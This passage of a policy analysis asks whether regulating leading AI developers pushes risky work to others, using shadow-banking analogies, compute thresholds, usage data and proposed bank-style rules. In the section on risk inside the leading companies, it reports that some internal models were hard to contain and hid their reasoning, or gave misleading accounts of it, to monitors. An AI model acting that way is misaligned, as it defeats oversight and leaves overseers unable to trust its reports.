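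Money is another obstacle, because a company that gives away its model has to earn income another way, such as by running the model for customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. The leading developers can also improve their models using feedback from their many customers, which a developer cannot easily collect when people run copies of its model privately.

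Followers also need people who can run large training projects, and few people can. AI might eventually make up for this shortage, but a test that Mantell and Stewart describe suggests that it could not yet do so reliably. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, and even the best struggled to design informative experiments and interpret the results. Open-weight models had trouble even with well-defined tasks such as coding, so a developer that relied on them would get less help than the leaders get from their own models.

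### Would oversight speed this up?

The timing suggests that most of the spread is diffusion rather than avoidance of regulation. Open-weight models were only two to four months behind the leading models in 2024 and early 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models or California's law took effect. Researchers had ordinary reasons to make training cheaper, and companies had ordinary reasons to publish models, such as attracting customers and outside developers.

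Oversight would speed up the spread only if it gave followers something they would otherwise have lacked. If rules delayed the leaders' products or made those products refuse more requests, some customers might pay a follower instead, and the follower could spend the money on computing. Skilled staff might move to followers for similar reasons. If the leaders had to train less, others might be able to get chips that the leaders would have bought.

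But oversight of the leading developers could also slow their followers down. Followers learn from the methods the leaders publish and sometimes from the answers the leaders' models give. If the leaders progressed more slowly or shared less, followers would have less to copy.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader has trained a model with 10^26 operations and a follower can afford only 10^25. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the follower can match the model in about 15 months. Oversight could shorten that time by sending the follower enough customers to double its computing, or lengthen it by slowing the spread of better methods so that the yearly gain is only fourfold.

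| Effect of oversight | Operations the follower can afford | Yearly efficiency gain | Months until it can match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 6× | 15 |
| The follower gains customers | 2 × 10^25 | 6× | 11 |
| Better methods spread more slowly | 10^25 | 4× | 20 |
| Both | 2 × 10^25 | 4× | 14 |

The follower matches the model within two years in every case, including the one without oversight. In the second row, oversight brings that date forward by between four and five months, and only that difference counts as migration. In the last row, the two effects nearly cancel out.

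## Has oversight of the leading developers pushed risky work elsewhere?

Little evidence so far suggests that oversight has moved risky AI development away from the leading companies. But the main legal duties on AI developers have applied for less than a year and a half, and no published study seems to have distinguished risky work that moved because of oversight from work that spread to other developers for other reasons. The closest thing to an experiment came in June 2026, when a US government order took one leading model, Claude Fable 5, off the market for 18 days. Use of a rival Chinese model rose during that time, but the rise had other likely causes.

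### What would count as evidence

To show convincingly that oversight pushed risky work elsewhere, researchers need a change in the rules, a comparable activity that the change didn't affect, and a measurable shift in development, staff, money or use. Suppose a new rule covers large companies' coding models but not their image generators. Over the next year, smaller companies' share of coding work rises by 10 percentage points and their share of image work rises by 8. If both shares would have risen equally without the rule, the rule explains 2 of the 10 points and diffusion explains the other 8, though someone who looked only at coding would attribute all 10 to the rule.

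A shift in use is the easiest kind to measure, because some online services publish their traffic, but it is the weakest evidence about risky development. A customer who switches to an existing model has not caused anyone to build a more dangerous one, though the customer's money may help pay for the next model.

The studies of banks drew on years of data. The mortgage research compared 2008 with 2015, and most banks ignored the leveraged-lending guidance for its first 20 months. The AI rules are newer. The EU's duties for general-purpose models date from August 2025, California's law dates from January 2026, and New York's has yet to take effect. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Developers probably planned many of the models they released in 2026 before California's law applied.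 Complying with that law also costs a large company little compared with training a model, so even a good study might find almost no effect.

### Training runs just below the thresholds

A developer can avoid a compute threshold by ending its training run just short of it. If many did so, a chart of models by training compute would show a cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations and a gap just above. Economists look for the same pattern in incomes to find people who keep their earnings just under the point where a higher tax rate begins.

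Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI, and there are few models to run it on. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10^25 operations at about 30 in April 2025, with only two above 10^26. Suppose that, without any rule, 12 models would fall between half the threshold and the threshold, and another 12 between the threshold and twice that level. If five developers each kept one model below the threshold, the counts would become 17 and 7. That shift would be noticeable if the compute figures were exact, but many are outsiders' estimates, and an error of a factor of two could easily put a model on the wrong side of the line.

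Developers' own reports would not be enough to show whether risky work has moved elsewhere either. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing compute rules include no independent technical way to check the reported amounts of compute or whether a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

A shortfall against forecasts would also be hard to spot. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects a median of 81 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. If 30 of those 81 models stayed below the threshold, the total of 51 would still be within the range.

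Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. It probably wasn't staying below that threshold deliberately, since it has asked legislators to lower it. Smaller companies might have different motives, and they have disclosed less.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company had let only a few customers use because of its hacking ability. On June 12, the company received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company turned both models off for everyone rather than screen users by nationality. Its other models stayed available.

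The order came from outside any standing system of oversight. Ten days earlier, Trump had set up a framework for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release, but participation was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. If that is correct, the third premise of the migration argument was true from the first day, because people could find the same flaws with another company's model.

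The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, which agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Thomas writes that informal negotiations had ended both restrictions by late July.

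The best available data on what users did come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website. It measures traffic in tokens (the pieces of words that models process) on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Its table groups some companies together.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic (%) | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
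|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Others | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

The post concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 points of share after the order and that most of them went to GLM. It measures the loss from the week when Anthropic released Fable 5. Compared with the week before that, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points, and its traffic grew by more than a fifth because OpenRouter as a whole was growing. The four other Chinese companies lost 8.5 points between the second week and the fourth, nearly three times as much as Anthropic. GLM may well have won most of its new users from those companies.

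GLM's starting share of zero also looks wrong. According to the post's own daily figures, the older GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, almost 2% of the traffic.

Those daily figures are a better guide to timing. On Monday, June 15, the first working day after the order, GLM-5.1 handled 50 billion tokens, fewer than usual. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, the day Z.ai announced a new model, GLM-5.2, according to the post. (*Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* [Shen, 2026] dates the launch to June 13.) So users turned to GLM when Z.ai had a new model to offer, not as soon as Fable 5 disappeared, and many might have tried GLM-5.2 anyway. The order may have made them more curious about it, but one month of traffic on one platform can't show by how much.

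GLM-5.2 cost about a tenth as much per token as Fable 5, and cheap models were already gaining share quickly. Chinese open models rose from about 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2025 to more than half by June 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). Their share grew by an average of at least four percentage points a month, and nearly all of that growth came before the order.

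Price also seems to have held Fable 5 back after its return. 财闻's *高价AI模型Fable5需求停滞，平价模型正颠覆行业惯例* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Financial Times article, cites data on the AI spending of 70,000 companies. Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of their spending on Anthropic's models in the two and a half months after its release. The order partly explains this, because customers could not buy the model for about a quarter of that time. Anthropic had also brought it back with a weekly usage cap.

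Even if every new GLM user had come from Fable 5, the order would have shifted only the use of AI to Z.ai, not its development. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 within days of the order, so it must have trained the model beforehand. The order could have affected Z.ai's later models by bringing the company money and customers, but nobody has measured that.

The clearest complaint about harm came from about 100 cybersecurity experts who called on the government to reverse the order, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). They said the order took a useful tool away from people who protect computer systems while a Chinese model filled the gap. Losing that tool would harm defenders even if no attacker changed models.

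Any lasting effect probably comes from changes in customers' plans. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advised companies to consider export controls when choosing AI suppliers. A company that follows this advice may keep a second model ready, perhaps an open-weight one that no government can switch off. Most customers had little reason to abandon Anthropic altogether, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few had built anything around it.

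### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted more time to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), and said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects such as alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

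The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate slightly understates the effect.

The group's model simulates a loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Delaying one training run does not stop the loop, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the AI they have. A rough calculation, much simpler than the group's, shows how a six-week delay could set research back by only about two days. If the next AI model would make research 5% faster than the current one, work that would take 42 days with the new model would take about 44 days without it.

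A delay that recurs with every model has a much larger effect, because each delay also holds up the research that produces the next model. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, generously assuming that the wait applied to every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

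None of this tests the migration argument, because no rule caused the training delay. Anthropic chose it and can end it, and OpenAI and Google don't have to do the same. If customers or researchers leave Anthropic for either of them, the work moves from one closely watched company to another. If a rule bound all the leading developers, none of them could gain by ignoring it, so companies outside the rule would be most likely to benefit.

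Who benefits from a delay also depends on how long it lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a six-week delay at Anthropic mainly helps its American rivals, while a year-long halt at all the leading US companies could let Chinese developers catch up.

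The AI Futures Project disputes part of that reasoning in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less to copy. No binding slowdown has happened, so there are no data to show which effect would be larger.

### Products withheld from the EU

Companies have kept AI products out of Europe. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. iPhone users there began to get them the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its main difficulty was with how privacy law applied to training on Europeans' data.

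Both announcements came more than a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and neither concerned rules against catastrophic risks. Europeans went without some features while the same companies continued to develop them. These cases do support the second premise of the migration argument, since they suggest that a company will give up a large market for a while if it finds the rules costly or unclear. But this would count as migration only if another developer served the customers left behind. One sign of that would be open-weight models gaining users faster in Europe than elsewhere after a company withheld a product.

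A clearer case would be a developer that moved researchers or training out of the EU to escape the AI Act. But the Act would still apply if the developer sold the resulting model in the EU, which removes much of the reason to move.

### The risk inside the leading companies

The strongest warnings concern the companies that the new laws already cover. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources said these models were far more capable than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to the people monitoring them.

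The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely than others to talk to a reporter. But public evidence supports parts of the account. An unreleased OpenAI model was behind the Hugging Face hack, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. In the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development.

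OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having such models.

The high level of risk at the leading companies suggests that the third premise, that others can carry on the same activity, is currently false for the most dangerous work, though it doesn't rule out that some activity has moved. Z.ai can take over a customer's coding tasks, but there is no sign that it can train models as capable as those these employees describe. So oversight of a few large developers can cover the worst current risks even if some of their ordinary business goes elsewhere.

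That advantage may last only months, since open-weight models have been following closely behind the best publicly available models. Some employees want to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. This would stop competitors from distilling them through public products, but it would also hide them from outside researchers.

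## Where does the comparison with banking fail?

The biggest weaknesses in the comparison with banking are that current AI rules cost developers far less than capital rules cost banks, and that only a few companies have enough chips for the most advanced training. Both differences weaken the warning from shadow banking, but others strengthen it. A developer that escapes oversight doesn't give up deposit insurance, as a bank would. A copied model adds to the original instead of replacing it, and a small developer could do harm far out of proportion to its size.

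### Few firms, with less to hold them

Oversight covers fewer firms in AI than in banking. American regulators supervise thousands of banks, while the heaviest AI duties in California and New York probably apply to ten companies at most. New York also exempts universities' academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

There are good reasons to concentrate on so few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a widely used AI system to a large financial institution, because hundreds of millions of people and businesses may depend on it. A single successful attack on the model could cause failures across the economy, even if the model has no catastrophic abilities. Regulating the many firms that adapt these models could be a poor substitute for regulating the few that build them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025)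 analyses a simplified market with one general developer and one specialist that adapts its product. If weak safety rules apply only to the specialist, the general developer can cut its spending on safety, and the finished product may be less safe than with no rules.

The best objection to the banking comparison is that banks can't easily leave the regulated system. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, points out that a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which gives its supervisors leverage. Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang (2023), in *Fenceposts Without a Fence*, likewise describe the perimeter around American banks as a grant of privileges with limits on their use. AI companies get nothing comparable in return for accepting supervision. Koonin writes that a company that found supervision intolerable could "relocate, distribute, or open-source".

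Leaving would still be expensive, since a company that moved abroad would need chips, data centres and staff there. Governments also have power over companies at home. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic turned off two models for every customer after receiving an export control order. Koonin thinks bank-style examiners could make domestic developers more transparent and accountable, as long as nobody expects them to control AI development worldwide. His objection is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer can publish one without moving any staff abroad, and no government can then supervise all the copies.

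### The cost of compliance

Before 2008, holding full capital against a conduit's loans would have cost a bank about four times what the conduit earned. No current AI law imposes a cost nearly that large relative to what the regulated activity earns.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 operations, and longer for larger models. The estimate also included the cost of outside testing, documentation and quality management.

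| Training operations | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €2.0 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These are rough estimates from a group that wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were discussing. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate from 2021, that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. Both could be right if most compliance costs are fixed. A bill of €400,000, which the same paper gives as a high estimate for some types of system, is 17% of a €2.4 million project but only 0.02% of a €2 billion one. Rules that covered everyone would therefore take the largest share of small developers' budgets, and these are the firms that risky work might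 move to if the rules didn't cover them.

Estimated compliance costs are also low in the United States. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the Commerce Department expected a proposed reporting rule for frontier developers to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups called this estimate far too low, but even the highest figure Rinehart quotes for the rule, $815,500 a year per company, is less than 0.1% of a $1 billion research budget.

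According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with little oversight. The paper disputes that safety rules slow developers down as much as this warning implies. A company that opposes a rule also has an obvious reason to hint that it might leave.

The laws are easy to comply with partly because they have companies write their own rules. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging that companies should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains that in California, the commitments in a company's framework are legally binding. But the company chooses those commitments, whereas a regulator sets a bank's minimum capital. A developer that finds its framework too strict could promise less in the next version, which would be much easier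 than moving the work to another firm.

Mandatory delays could make AI oversight much more like bank capital rules. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will soon do much of the testing and paperwork, making compliance even cheaper, but that no software can shorten a waiting period fixed by law. Suppose a rule kept the leading companies' new models off the market for six months. Raschka's comparison put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026. If that gap held, customers could download an open-weight model as good as the delayed one three months before the delayed one went on sale. The gap might widen, since open-weight developers would have less to learn from, but the leading companies would still have a strong reason to avoid such a rule.

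### Scarce chips and free copies

When a bank gives up a loan, many other lenders could make it instead, including pension funds, insurers and hedge funds. By contrast, few developers have the chips to replace a leading AI company. Koonin disagrees, writing that for a determined actor "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". That may be enough to train a modest model or alter an open-weight one, but the best general models still come from three companies with enormous data centres.

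So outsiders can't yet do the most dangerous work, but they can do much of what the leaders were doing some months ago. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that oversight of the largest developers would still be necessary even if dangerous abilities spread widely, because the newest models would bring risks that older ones don't. That is a good reason to keep overseeing those developers, but doing so doesn't help with the older abilities that have already spread.

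Those abilities spread by copying, which changes the arithmetic of leakage. The formula for bank lending was:

change in total risk = −x(1 − L × r)

As before, L is the share of lost bank lending that reappears elsewhere, and r is its relative risk. The formula treats outside lending as a replacement. If a fund makes a loan that a bank refused, the borrower still has only one loan, so L will rarely be much above 1. But a developer still has its model after a thousand other people have downloaded it. Nothing has to leave the overseen company for risk to grow elsewhere, so L has no natural upper limit. A better formula for AI is:

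change in total risk = −x + c(n₁ − n₀)

Now x is the fall in risk at the overseen developers, and c is the average risk from each copy held by anyone else. The number of copies is n₀ without oversight and n₁ with it. The first n₀ copies are attributed to diffusion, and any beyond that count as migration. Suppose that x is 60 units, c is 0.02 units and n₀ is 2,000.

| Copies with oversight (n₁) | Change in risk from copies | Change in total risk |
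|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | −100 |
| 2,000 | 0 | −60 |
| 2,500 | +10 | −50 |
| 6,000 | +80 | +20 |

The last row is worse than anything likely in lending, where the total would rise only if the activity were riskier outside the banks. In the first row, the developer decides not to publish the model because of oversight, which removes all 2,000 copies from the calculation. Bank supervisors can't do the same, because stopping one bank's loan doesn't stop anyone else from lending. The decision whether to publish a model therefore matters far more than any single decision in banking. But oversight can affect that decision only if the developer is inside the regulatory perimeter, and current American thresholds leave out many publishers of open-weight models.

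The formula exaggerates the danger if it uses the same c for every copy. Most people who download a model do nothing harmful with it, and a criminal who already has one capable model gains little from another. The first few copies to reach dangerous users probably add much more danger than the next few thousand.

### What officials can see

When business moves from a bank to a fund, supervisors lose much of their information. At the bank, they could read internal documents, question staff and start from audited accounts that measure everything in the same currency. AI regulators would lose less because they have less to begin with, and most of what a federal oversight system would need does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an OpenAI proposal for such a system and found that it described its plan to override state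 laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessor institutions.

Kwon and Casper found that officials may know little even about the internal models of the companies they oversee. Officials can study an open-weight model from an unsupervised developer more freely, since anyone can download and test it, but they can't see who has altered it or what those people are doing with it. The premise that officials see less outside the companies they oversee therefore holds for how AI models are used, but only partly for the models themselves.

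Training is also hard to observe from outside. Koonin says inspectors can look for the large plants and rare materials that nuclear weapons need, and suppliers can screen the DNA orders that biological weapons may require. He sees no equivalent for AI, because training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks like weather forecasting. This is a fair point about models of that size, but it is less convincing for the largest training runs, which need so many scarce chips that officials could ask a small number of suppliers and cloud companies about them.

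Finance also has market prices for risk. If lenders think a fund has become riskier, they can charge it more, and regulators can watch the rate. Mehta points out that no market continually prices the danger of an AI developer in this way. This difference is real but easy to overrate, since in August 2007 the interest rate that conduits paid for overnight money jumped only after the run had begun.

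### One developer may be enough

Harm from shadow banks reached the public through runs, rescues and lost credit. A fund can lose only what it owns and what it has borrowed, so a very small fund usually does little damage unless others panic, which can make total losses much larger than the fund's own. Tarullo describes how, after the first two bank failures of March 2023, the authorities took extraordinary measures over a weekend because they feared the trouble would spread to many mid-sized regional banks.

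Harm from AI can reach people without passing through other firms. If someone uses a model to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, the victims may never have dealt with its developer. The developer's market share is therefore almost useless for estimating how many people could be hurt.

In lending, a very small shift of activity away from regulated firms would hardly matter, but in AI it could outweigh the benefit of oversight. Suppose that each of five leading developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If oversight reduces each developer's chance to 0.5%, the combined chance falls to 2.5%. But if the oversight also causes a careless newcomer to appear, with a 4% chance of its own, the total rises to 6.4%. A second such newcomer raises it to 10.1%, which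 is worse than no oversight, even though the two newcomers might have less than 1% of the market between them.

Small developers usually have weaker models, so 4% may be far too high. If their models can't cause a catastrophe, the newcomers add nothing to the total. But it is risky to assume they can't, because tests showed GLM-5.3 coming close to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's restricted model within about five months. The danger depends on whether a lag of a few months keeps the necessary abilities out of reach, and that may differ between hacking and biology.

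Central banks and governments can also rescue banks in a panic, but Mehta notes that nobody could do the same if a harmful AI system spread. Officials can repair software or shut down servers they control, but they can't undo a death or recall every copy of a model. Prevention therefore matters more in AI than in finance, and a leak is more serious.

### Mehta's Basel rules for AI

Mehta's July 2026 paper is the most detailed attempt to apply bank regulation to AI. It proposes a warning and response system for models that companies use internally. Testers inside and outside the companies would report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, which would pass them to expert groups with plans ready for each type of threat. The other half of the proposal adapts six parts of Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 crisis.

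| Basel III rule for banks | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| More capital against riskier assets | More testing, time and outside audits for riskier models |
| Stricter standards for the most important banks | Stricter standards for "Systemically Important AI Institutions" |
| Extra capital when credit is growing fast | Tighter controls when AI abilities are growing fast |
| Public disclosure | Published figures on computing, safety tests and incidents |
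| "Living wills" that plan for a bank's failure | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
| Technical experts at central banks | A government unit with AI experts |

The AI version of a capital requirement starts with a measure of how much damage a model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR, or "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies a model's training compute (C) by how independently it can act (A) and how many people and systems it can reach (R). A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. In Mehta's invented example, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations has an A of 0.70 and an R of 0.15, which gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed little about the model's tools, so the regulator uses the upper ends of its estimates, 0.85 and 0.25. The result is 6.4 × 10^25, above the example's threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier,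 so the company faces tougher rules because it withheld information.

Two other measures cover testing and reliability. In the same example, testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but these count as 588 of the required 1,000 because most of the testers were the company's own staff. The model also scores 0.62 for consistently safe behaviour, below the minimum of 0.75. The company would have to limit the model's network access, stop it from changing production software and pay for an independent evaluation.

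The "systemically important" label would apply to a whole company instead of one model. A company would qualify if its failure or compromise could damage the wider AI industry because of its abilities, its computing power or the number of businesses that depend on it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also suggests duties that grow with a company's importance. It cites the five tiers for global banks, where regulators keep the top tier empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. Mehta acknowledges that such labels are vulnerable to politics and cites FSOC's repeated policy changes.

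Mehta worries that strict rules could slow useful research or push work underground, creating what he calls "shadow AI". His main remedy is a moving perimeter that covers only frontier projects and the main suppliers of computing power. Because the perimeter would keep moving, developers would have less reason to stay just outside it. Smaller developers could test products under lighter supervision. Common minimum standards among the US, the EU and a third major power would leave developers fewer places to go to avoid the rules.

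A moving perimeter would help with developers that try to stay just under a threshold, but it could make the problem of followers worse. Because A and R compare each model with the industry's leaders, a model's score can fall while its abilities stay the same. If the most independent system's measured independence doubles, an older model's A drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and its ECAR halves, even though it can help an attacker as much as before. A perimeter that follows the frontier needs some fixed minimum for dangerous abilities, or models will leave it simply because better ones exist.

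Mehta also assumes the major companies will comply, and leaves rogue developers for future work. This excludes many of the firms and people that risky work would most likely move to. The proposal would begin as a voluntary pilot because neither of the two US agencies Mehta suggests has the power to demand incident reports.

Mehta lists several ways the comparison with Basel fails. Besides the missing market prices and the missing rescuer, he notes that AI has nothing like a balance sheet, since nobody can add up a system's abilities and check the total. AI abilities also change within weeks or months, while credit booms last for years, so supervisors would have much less time to decide. His strongest objection to his own plan is that it might borrow the precise-looking ratios of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work, and so give false assurance.

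Mehta replies that he borrows the purpose of each bank rule, not its exact form, and that the scores are early measurements to test and correct. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it would not justify relying on the scores yet. The paper proposes a design and reports no experiment. He suggests staging incidents, such as an attempt to steal an internal AI agent, to see whether companies and officials respond faster with his system than without it.

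## Which forms of oversight would limit migration, and at what cost?

Oversight would probably limit migration best if some duties applied to renting computing power and deploying models, as well as to training the most capable ones. Officials could cover many developers with a simple register and reserve the most expensive supervision for a few. But each extension of the rules would burden small firms and open research, and none would reach a person who runs an altered open-weight model on their own computer.

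### How strict can a rule be before firms avoid it?

Kinda Hachem of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York describes a model of this problem in Liberty Street Economics' *How Shadow Banking Reshapes the Optimal Mix of Regulation* (2025). In the model, as in the first section's example, banks may have to sell assets cheaply if many lenders withdraw at once. A bank can prepare by holding cash and setting a penalty for lenders who withdraw during a crisis.

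Banks prepare too little for a crisis because part of the benefit goes to other banks. Suppose each bank has to raise 20 and buyers pay 80 for every 100 of loans, so each must sell 25 of loans. If every bank had held 5 more in cash, each would need to raise only 15, which at the old price would mean selling about 19. But with fewer loans for sale, buyers might pay 90, and each bank would sell only about 17. A single bank ignores this effect on the price when it decides how much cash to hold. The regulator therefore sets two minimums, one for cash, which applies all the time, and one for the withdrawal penalty, which matters only in a crisis.

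Banks can get around both rules. To avoid the cash rule, a bank moves some of its funding to a vehicle outside the regulatory perimeter, much like a conduit, and pays lenders extra interest to move with it. To undo the penalty, it promises its lenders credit lines for use in a crisis. Lenders still formally pay the penalty, but the bank offsets it by lending them money. These credit lines cost the bank nothing until a crisis, when it has to raise even more money to fund them.

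If the regulator knows what avoidance costs, it should make each rule just mild enough that banks prefer to obey it. For example, if moving loans worth 100 off its books costs a bank 3, the bank will obey a cash rule that costs it 2 and avoid one that costs 4. The crisis penalty is harder to set, because banks pay for avoiding it only in a crisis and ignore how their sales push down prices for everyone else.

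A regulator that doesn't know these costs may cause some avoidance even with the best available policy. Mistakes about the crisis penalty do more damage, since they deepen the crisis and lead to a larger bailout unless the government can commit to a limit beforehand. Banks that expect a bailout also have more reason to avoid the cash rule. This is mostly theory, but Hachem reports some evidence from bonds that absorb losses when a bank gets into trouble. Banks that issued more of these bonds also provided more credit lines, possibly to protect the buyers. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to estimate the credit lines from banks' accounts.

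If the same logic holds for AI, regulators can limit migration by weakening a rule, making it cheaper to obey, or making it harder to avoid. But nobody has good estimates of what avoiding a given rule would cost a developer or its customers, so regulators would be working with poor information.

### Five designs for AI

Each of these designs would cover some cases that California's and New York's thresholds miss.

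| Design | Who it could add | Who could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Company triggers, with designation of evaders | A laboratory that splits itself up to stay small | An independent developer just behind the leaders |
| Duties on dangerous capabilities | A small developer with a dangerous model | A developer whose model nobody tests |
| Duties on computing providers | Unknown customers that rent many chips | Anyone with their own chips, or a provider abroad |
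| Registration | Developers officials have not heard of | People who use a downloaded copy privately |
| Duties on deployers | Businesses that switch to a foreign or open-weight model | Individuals and criminals |

### Company triggers and designation

A law could cover every company above a certain size, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would, and also let officials add companies one at a time. Thomas combines the two approaches. His trigger would cover any organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. The supervising agency, not the industry, would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities.

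Designation makes avoidance less attractive, because a laboratory that paid to split itself up could find that officials had designated the pieces. But designation would not help with a competitor that is small for ordinary reasons. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations because it can't afford more has not evaded anything, even if its model is nearly as dangerous as the leaders'.

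FSOC's list of nonbank companies is empty, which is a reason to doubt that officials would use such a power for long. But Thomas's narrower ground might hold up better in court than the one FSOC used for MetLife, which required an estimate of losses. Officials might find it easier to prove from company records that a developer had arranged its affairs to avoid a rule than to estimate losses.

### Duties that follow the danger

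Lawmakers could instead place duties on anyone whose model has a dangerous ability. Moving the work to another developer would not avoid these duties, because they would apply to that developer too. Senate negotiators were drafting a similar bill in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court.

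Stan relays a Reuters report that named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. In practice, the draft would have started with much the same companies as a list of large firms. The two would differ if a fourth company caught up, because the draft's duties could apply to it without a vote to designate it.

Somebody has to test a model to find out whether the duties apply, and the negotiators disagreed about who should do it. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts. Testing every model would be expensive. If 1,000 developers each released a model, 10 of the models were dangerous, and a thorough test cost $100,000, testing them all would cost $100 million, or $10 million for each dangerous model found. A cheap first test could rule out most of the harmless models, but it would probably miss some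 dangerous ones.

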